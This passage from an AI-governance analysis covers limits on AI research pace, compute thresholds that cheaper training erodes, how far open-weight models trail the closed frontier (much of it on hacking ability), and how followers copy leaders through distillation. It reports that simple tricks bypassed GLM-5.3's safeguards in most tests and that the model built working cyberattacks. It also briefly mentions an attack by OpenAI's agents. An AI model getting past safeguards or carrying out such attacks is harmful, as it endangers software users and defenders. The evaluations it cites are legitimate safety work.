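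Limits on research are the most intrusive part. Barnett thinks some limits would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, because better methods reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. He suggests tracking leading researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to take part, and interviews are much less useful once AI systems do the research.

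### Cost, error and the boundary of safety research

One objection is that a pause could end the investment that AI progress depends on. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that recent progress comes mostly from growing investment, which needs momentum and market confidence. If investors lost that confidence, progress might slow to the rate at which chips improve, and humanity might never get the benefits of superintelligence.

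In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers a permanent stop very unlikely, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She also thinks that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much. That argument is strong for readers who share her view of the danger but much weaker for those who think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

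The cost also depends on the policy. Under the 70/25 split, a company still earns money from most of its chips. If the example company raised the share of its compute that serves customers from 19% to 70%, customers would have 3.7 times as much compute and would probably get cheaper and faster service. But the company would have to cut prices to sell the extra capacity, and it would have less reason to buy chips for the next generation of models. The nine-month rule costs less at first, because a company can still train and sell new models while it waits to use them in research.

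Governments might also choose a bad rule or apply it badly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that nobody has agreed on what pacing means in practice, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed mechanism if experts do not work out good ones soon. To address this risk, the AI Futures Project proposes starting with trials. Reserving a minimum of 5% to 20% of compute for published safety research would be useful in itself, and would show whether auditors can do their job before much depends on them.

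The weakest part of the group's August proposal is its claim that the US government could impose pacing immediately. One commenter objects that no federal law mentions compute shares or capability limits. The closest, the Defense Production Act, exists to make factories produce more, and a court might not let the president use it to limit computing in data centres. The same commenter expects a new law and its detailed rules to take four to six years. Others reply that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the government has already given AI companies orders this year with doubtful authority. Congress could probably act quickly after a disaster, but by then it would be too late for the rule to serve much of its purpose.

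The strongest objection to the 25% minimum is that safety and capabilities research overlap. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety, but it also makes the model a better product. If auditors had to classify every experiment, a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the results of the research they do with their safety allocation. A company that used the allocation to improve capabilities would be funding research for its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors would only need to confirm that the results were public. The minimum allocation would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and rise towards 25% if the arrangement worked.

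Publication can also make the safety research worse, because researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's best models if the code would reveal how those models work. The scheme would therefore let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and let auditors approve further exceptions. In another version, which the group considers competitive with this one, the research stays private and auditors check its purpose and estimate how much it would improve the company's products. This protects secrets but requires the difficult judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

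Any useful capabilities research that gets published is also available to developers the rule doesn't cover. American companies would learn from each other while under the same limit, but a Chinese or open-weight developer could apply the same results with all of its chips. The minimum would then shorten the time those developers need to catch up, which determines how much of the delay society can use.

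## How cheaper training weakens limits set in compute

Training compute is a convenient basis for regulation because it is easy to count and stronger models have generally needed more of it. But as methods and data improve, developers can build increasingly strong models without exceeding a fixed compute limit.

### How fast the requirement falls

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the factor is *r*, the requirement drops to a tenth in ln 10/ln *r* years. A capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ after about 2.1 years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest.

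The estimates are so far apart partly because they measure different things. The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only improvements in pre-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho raises his best guess to 10, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He also acknowledges a weakness in the earlier paper, which assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports a factor of only 1.6, but it holds the data and model size fixed, which excludes other ways of saving compute.

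The factor of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). For each of several capability levels, Scher identified the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average across the levels is about 60, and the median is 16. One level gives a factor of 2 and another about 30,000, so the method is sensitive to a few unusual models. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

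A commenter on Scher's post thought even the median was somewhat high. Newer models may score higher partly because they were trained to do well on the benchmarks, and many use extra compute to reason when they answer, which isn't counted as training compute. But the commenter agreed that 3 was too low, and predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year.

Scher measures how quickly followers can match a capability that already exists. Followers can progress faster than the frontier because they know the capability is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Their rate of progress is the relevant one for a rule meant to keep an existing capability from spreading.

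| Yearly reduction | Basis | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP to become 10²⁴ | Threshold that covers the same capability after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, all training | 1 year | 10²³ |
| 20-fold | Scher's overall estimate, followers | 9 months | 2.5 × 10²² |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average, followers | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

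Barnett warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An H100, which is much more powerful than a consumer chip, performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year at 40% of its top speed. If training a dangerous model took 10²⁵ FLOP today, one H100 could train an equivalent model in a year once the requirement had fallen 800-fold. A fall that large would take about six years at the slow rate and less than two at the fast one, though nobody knows whether either trend can continue that far.

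### A strong open model below the European line

Epoch AI's compute estimates and ECI scores for individual models show that the legal thresholds already do a poor job of separating strong models from weak ones.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (US states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open weights) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 | No | No |
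| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores only two points below GPT-5, though its estimated training compute is about an eleventh as large. It falls below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for the EU AI Act's strictest duties, while the much weaker GPT-4 is above it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, is just below the threshold, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

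The comparison between Kimi and GPT-5 is rough. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two ECI scores overlap almost completely. Open-weight models also tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, so Kimi's ECI score may be too high. Taken at face value, the comparison gives a 170-fold yearly fall in the compute requirement, nearly three times the top of Barnett's range. Some of that difference probably reflects how efficient each company is. Grok 4 seems to have used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 for a lower score, though it came out only a month earlier. Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3, whose compute is better known, gives a yearly fall of at least 2.8-fold.

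These estimates may also leave out the compute used to train the teacher, the stronger model whose outputs a distilled model learns from. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute, but training both models took more compute than training BERT alone. If Moonshot trained Kimi partly on the outputs of larger models, the figure of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP understates the compute used to produce Kimi.

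EU guidance counts some of this extra compute. A provider must include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a model is distilled from a larger one, the larger model's compute counts as well, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Kimi's total under the EU rules could therefore be higher than Epoch AI's estimate, though a European regulator would find it hard to establish what a Chinese company trained on. In practice, the compute needed to train the teacher model does little to stop capabilities from spreading, because someone else has already trained it and the next follower needs only enough compute to train the student.

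### Why the frontier is easier to limit than older capabilities

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) identifies two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model on the same budget, so the largest investors usually reach new capabilities first.

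Suppose a leading company trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a small developer with 10²⁴, and training methods then become ten times as efficient. The small developer can now match a model that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, while the leader can build one that would have taken 10²⁷. The small developer has gained a capability the leader already had, but the leader still has a hundred times as much compute.

Suppose a government caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP. The leader can then use only a tenth as much compute per training run, so new capabilities arrive later. The cap doesn't affect the small developer, which was already training well below it. Once training methods become ten times more efficient, that developer can legally reproduce a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the cap began. To prevent this, the government would have to lower the cap to a level that many more companies and universities can reach,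 and keep lowering it as methods improve.

Pilz and colleagues assume that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Open-weight releases let developers use models that others trained, so a cap on training cannot stop a capability from spreading once an open-weight model has it.

Some evidence suggests that small developers benefit less from new methods than large ones do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. They estimate that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

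If that is right, a cap on the largest runs also keeps leaders from getting the full benefit of their methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this pattern as moderate evidence that restricting research on algorithms would be ineffective without limits on compute. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³ FLOP. Ho also thinks better data may explain most of the progress, and techniques such as distillation and synthetic data are especially useful for small models.

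The leaders' advantage may also stop mattering for some tasks. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so better models were of little use after that. Similarly, an attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack. Defenders with better models can sometimes compensate, for instance by detecting cyberattacks automatically. But Pilz and colleagues point out that defenders with a very capable protein model may still not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

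### Gains after training

A threshold for training compute also misses improvements people make to a finished model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that such improvements weaken rules based on a model's capabilities at release.

One such improvement is longer inference, in which a model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem and combines them. With such a technique, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another is scaffolding, software that gives a model tools, manages its instructions or divides work among several copies of it. Once someone publishes a scaffold, anyone can copy it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a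 previously unknown security flaw.

Ho lists an earlier estimate that individual improvements after pre-training usually help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. At a factor of ten, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ but remain under the EU threshold. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, people who modify a model generally take on a provider's duties under EU rules only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most tools and scaffolds involve no training, so adding them generally would not trigger those duties.

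It is less clear how much the cost of inference limits these gains. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, a price that would deter few criminals. The critic of Scher's post replies that cost still matters for the hardest tasks models can currently do. Barnett adds that if dangerous performance required enough inference, only large clusters could supply it, and governments might already be monitoring those.

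### Possible repairs

A regulator could lower the threshold as training needs less compute, but would have to guess how fast that need will fall. If the regulator lowered the threshold threefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability fell twentyfold, the threshold would be about 44 times too high after two years. Lowering it too fast would burden developers of harmless models.

Lower thresholds also require regulators to monitor smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, even at the slow rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Spreading training over many small sites would further weaken limits on cluster size.

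Regulators are also under pressure to raise thresholds. Developers' compute budgets keep growing, so more models exceed a fixed threshold each year, even though matching any particular model takes less compute over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns that this could overwhelm regulators and burden developers of less risky models. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would exceed the EU's threshold within months. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. That would let regulators concentrate on the largest training runs, but by Epoch AI's estimates it would exclude GPT-5 as well as Kimi. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but includes no formula for doing so, and as of April the Commission had not committed to an update.

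Capability tests let regulators assess danger without inferring it from compute. The Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk even if training it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But in February an internal document showed that the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for doing this (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). Open-weight models also have to be tested before release, since nobody can recall them afterwards, and testers cannot foresee every scaffold that users will build. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing what someone could get a model to do with a given budget and amount of time, instead of looking for its absolute limit.

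Regulators could still use compute to decide which models to test. A fairly low compute threshold could trigger a short test, and only models that did well on it would face the expensive duties. This seems better than relying on compute or test results alone, though it works only if developers report their models before release.

Rules aimed at companies could cover all of a large developer's work, including internal models and tools added after training, however little compute any one model used. The American state laws do this only in part, because their revenue test applies only to companies that also train above 10²⁶ FLOP. Company rules work well at the frontier because the companies that invest the most will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. In the formula min(*D*, *L*), these rules can increase *D*, the delay at the frontier, but do little to increase *L*, the time until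 an outsider catches up.

Company rules also don't cover the small developer who reproduces last year's best model or the user who adds tools to a downloaded one. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments develop defences against capabilities that spread this way, or intervene directly against the spread of the most dangerous ones.

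## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best publicly available closed models. Individual estimates range from three to ten months because testers choose different tasks and define catching up differently.

### How to calculate a calendar lag

An open model's calendar lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to score at least as high and its own release. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 on the ECI. In the table that Epoch AI published in May, the first closed model with at least that score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days behind, or about five months.

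Even in this simple case, the measured lag depends on the choice of closed model. GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October with a score of 150.2, was the best closed model until Gemini 3 Pro appeared. Kimi K2.6 scores between the two, and counting back to GPT-5 Pro, the last leader it beat, gives a lag of 195 days.

The lag also grows by one day each day until a better open model is released. By 28 May no open model in the table had scored higher than Kimi K2.6, so its lag had reached 191 days. Epoch AI therefore averages the daily lag over a period.

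To allow for error in the scores, Epoch AI also recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against Gemini 3 Pro, its lag on release day would fall to 131 days, because no closed model beat Gemini 3 Pro until 11 December.

With this lenient test, the average lag between January and May 2026 was four months. It would be six months if the open model needed a strictly higher score. The average gap in scores was 8 ECI points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and an average gap of 7 points.

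### The main measurements

The lag can also be measured on one test at a time, rather than with an index that combines many. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long after a closed model first passed a given score, such as 40%, an open model did the same. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such cases, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks. They were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train on.

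Governments have focused on measuring the gap in hacking ability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two open models. The stronger was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

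AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's American counterpart. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likened the same model to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 in hacking, which gives lags of six and four months respectively. Two months earlier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI had placed DeepSeek's best model eight months behind.

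GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry scored it on a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. In October it was the best open model on that index, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The newest figures, from 3 December, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

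| Measurement | Published | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average for January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average for January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 with the stricter test |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
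| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Smaller comparisons fall within the same range. A study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder covered in April, measured time horizons on 291 hacking tasks and found open models 5.7 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

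### Why the figures differ

Developers can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, or on very similar ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest how much this can inflate scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two tests require different skills, so leaked questions may not fully explain why the gap is wider on PortBench. But CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had described its model as stronger at coding than Opus 4.7.

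Old benchmarks can also hide a gap because every leading model now gets nearly full marks. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but these scores are little help in judging which is better at harder mathematics. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark is a product of its era, so comparing models from different years on one fixed set is a mistake.

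A developer's choice of tests can make the lag disappear. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws on the CyberGym benchmark. By that result alone, GLM-5.3 was ahead of the public frontier in August, but Barry's broader index put it more than half a year behind.

Private benchmarks also have problems, some of which exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' faulty settings can make a model perform worse. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks in the 17-benchmark analysis, which may have helped its closed models. But closed-model developers have more business customers, which gives them more feedback from real work, so the lag in everyday use could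 be even longer than on private tests.

Results also depend on how hard testers try to get the best out of a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai. AISI made no particular effort to tune the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce, matters more. In the Lyptus study, the time horizon of the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised from two million tokens to ten million. Unequal budgets can therefore make either open or closed models look better by comparison. Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's published scores for its July model all come from runs at maximum effort, usually with many more tokens than similar tests of its American rivals.

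Long tasks tend to show a larger gap than short ones, because they require a model to keep to a plan and recover from mistakes. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lacked persistence.

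All these comparisons leave out unreleased closed models, so they measure only the public gap, and the true gap is probably larger. Epoch AI says its four-month average may be too low because of unreleased models and open models' poor results on private benchmarks. Six months seems a better central estimate of the gap in general ability in mid-2026. It agrees with Epoch AI's stricter test and CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, and it was Mowshowitz's median guess for Kimi K3.

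### Is the gap narrowing?

The lag in general ability seems to have grown slightly from early 2025 to early 2026 and then shrunk. In the 17-benchmark analysis, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's average also rose from three months to four, although the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months. Since then, CAISI's estimate has fallen from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, and Raschka's figure of 93 days is the lowest of the year. But Raschka and CAISI use different methods, so the recent narrowing is only probable.

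For hacking, there is better evidence that the gap narrowed up to the middle of 2026, because AISI produced both estimates, six to ten months and then four to seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also suggests narrowing. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of Irregular's long hacking scenarios. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did in July.

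AISI's comparison covers closed models only up to February. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that open models might not match them as quickly. Barry's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is longer than most of AISI's estimates for GLM-5.2, but it comes from a different index, so it does not establish that the gap has widened again.

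If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months also means a growing gap in ability. When the time horizon doubled every seven months, a model four months ahead could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as the trailing model could. With a doubling every 129 days, it can complete tasks 1.9 times as long. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Kimi K3. He thinks it trails by fewer months than earlier open models did, but that "the months are denser now".

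### What it costs to run an open model

Downloading a leading open model is free, but running one takes far more memory than a home computer has. GLM-5.3 is built on a model with 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the precision CAISI used for GLM-5.2, its weights take about 700 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them is enough. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting that server would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use, which many companies and criminal groups could afford.

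The largest open models need more GPU memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of ten H200 GPUs.

Most users do not rent whole servers but pay a provider for each token. AISI compared the prices that developers advertise for their own services:

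| Comparison | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One network attack of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

The first row compares equal amounts of text, but DeepSeek V4 Pro got much less far into the network. The other two rows are fairer comparisons because both models succeeded every time. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, estimates that GLM-5.2 offers coding and agentic abilities similar to those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. A Mozilla report that puts Chinese open models four months behind also found them far cheaper, according to Tom's Hardware's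 *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Smaller open models take longer to reach a given level, but they run on a single gaming graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models of this size trailed the frontier by a year or less. In its table of ECI scores, Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scores 131. It came out in March 2025, six months after closed models first reached that level. Mistral's Magistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, reached 133 in June 2025, nine months after the first closed models did.

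These are the latest such cases in the table, which has no ECI scores for the 2026 models of similar size, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. If the pattern has continued, an ability that first appeared in a closed model in April 2026 would be available on a home computer by about April 2027. The delay may be longer for the long, complicated tasks on which even the largest open models fall behind.

### What the lag means for rules that cover only closed models

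The White House's voluntary framework for testing models before release reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If a government likewise limited the pace of closed developers alone, open models' lag would cap the useful delay (*L* in the earlier formula) at roughly six months, give or take some depending on the catch-up time.

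Open models therefore do little to undermine the short delays that companies and governments have tried so far, such as OpenAI's two training pauses. But they are a serious problem for the longer delay of a year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless the rule meant to create that delay also covers open developers or slows them indirectly.

A rule against misuse that covers only closed models also becomes much less effective once an open model has the same ability. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between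 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but independent tests also show that the model is dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of compute each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

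The head start was still valuable, and open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents.

Governments would also need to choose the right lag for each rule. Defenders who rely on a general index might expect to have four months to prepare, when the lag on the particular ability they fear is longer or shorter. Some control is still possible after the first open release, because for some months most people can run such a model only on rented servers. Cloud providers could check their customers during that time, but this would miss people who own their servers or rent them abroad. These checks stop working once a model with the same ability fits on a home computer.

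## How followers learn from leaders, and what could reduce it

Followers lag the leaders by about six months, which is surprisingly short given how much less compute they have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. If research compute quadruples each year, the earlier formula ln *k*/*g* puts a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute 20 months behind. Followers close much of that gap by using work the leaders have already done.

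### Downloadable weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the whole cost of training it. Going by Epoch AI's compute estimate, training Kimi K2.5 took the equivalent of about 450 H100 chips running for a year, not counting experiments. A single server with eight H200 chips can run the later open model GLM-5.3. Running thousands of copies at once, for example as research agents, still takes far more chips.

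Rival developers can study an open-weight model's design, continue training it on their own data, and see the probability it gives to every possible next token. Those probabilities are more useful for distillation than the text that a closed service returns. But the weights don't include the training data, the training code or any record of failed experiments, so a developer who wants to build something better from scratch still needs a research programme.

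People use this channel heavily. Hugging Face counted more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Alibaba's own count of over 300,000 models derived from Qwen is probably a better sign of how much others build on it. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now base products on Chinese open models.

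### Published research and staff who change jobs

Rivals can learn a method from a paper or code release, and even a bare announcement lets them know that an approach works. After Google DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team took about seven months to build a similar system from limited public information. Their system scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and used roughly half the training compute. Reasoning models spread faster, with DeepSeek releasing R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 used perhaps a tenth of o1's compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

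Epoch AI doubts that such copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. A follower has to work out which details matter and then train a new model. This might take three months, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be wasteful if they could simply copy. The leaders also read what followers publish, including DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and for reinforcement learning.

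Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open models take to catch up with the first closed model of a generation halves with each generation. This trend can't continue for long, because the lag would soon be shorter than the time it takes to train a model, but it suggests that followers are getting better at reconstructing what leaders do.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. Nobody has a good measure of how much work this saves their new employers. Differences in pay suggest that these moves help American rivals more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and says that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Governments could do little about movement between American companies.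 California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and such agreements would also make it harder for staff to leave over safety concerns.

### How much distillation saves

A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of compute because they pay for an expensive answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

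DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model into smaller Qwen models needed only about 4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, buying that much text from a closed model would cost $100,000. The results, which Epoch AI reproduces, show both the strength of the method and its limits:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
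|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller students stay close to the teacher in mathematics but fall far behind in science. Distillation reduces pre-training compute at least a hundredfold for mathematics, but only several-fold for the science test. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a good general model. Epoch AI calls the evidence on general ability patchy and guesses that the saving is several-fold. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of the method.

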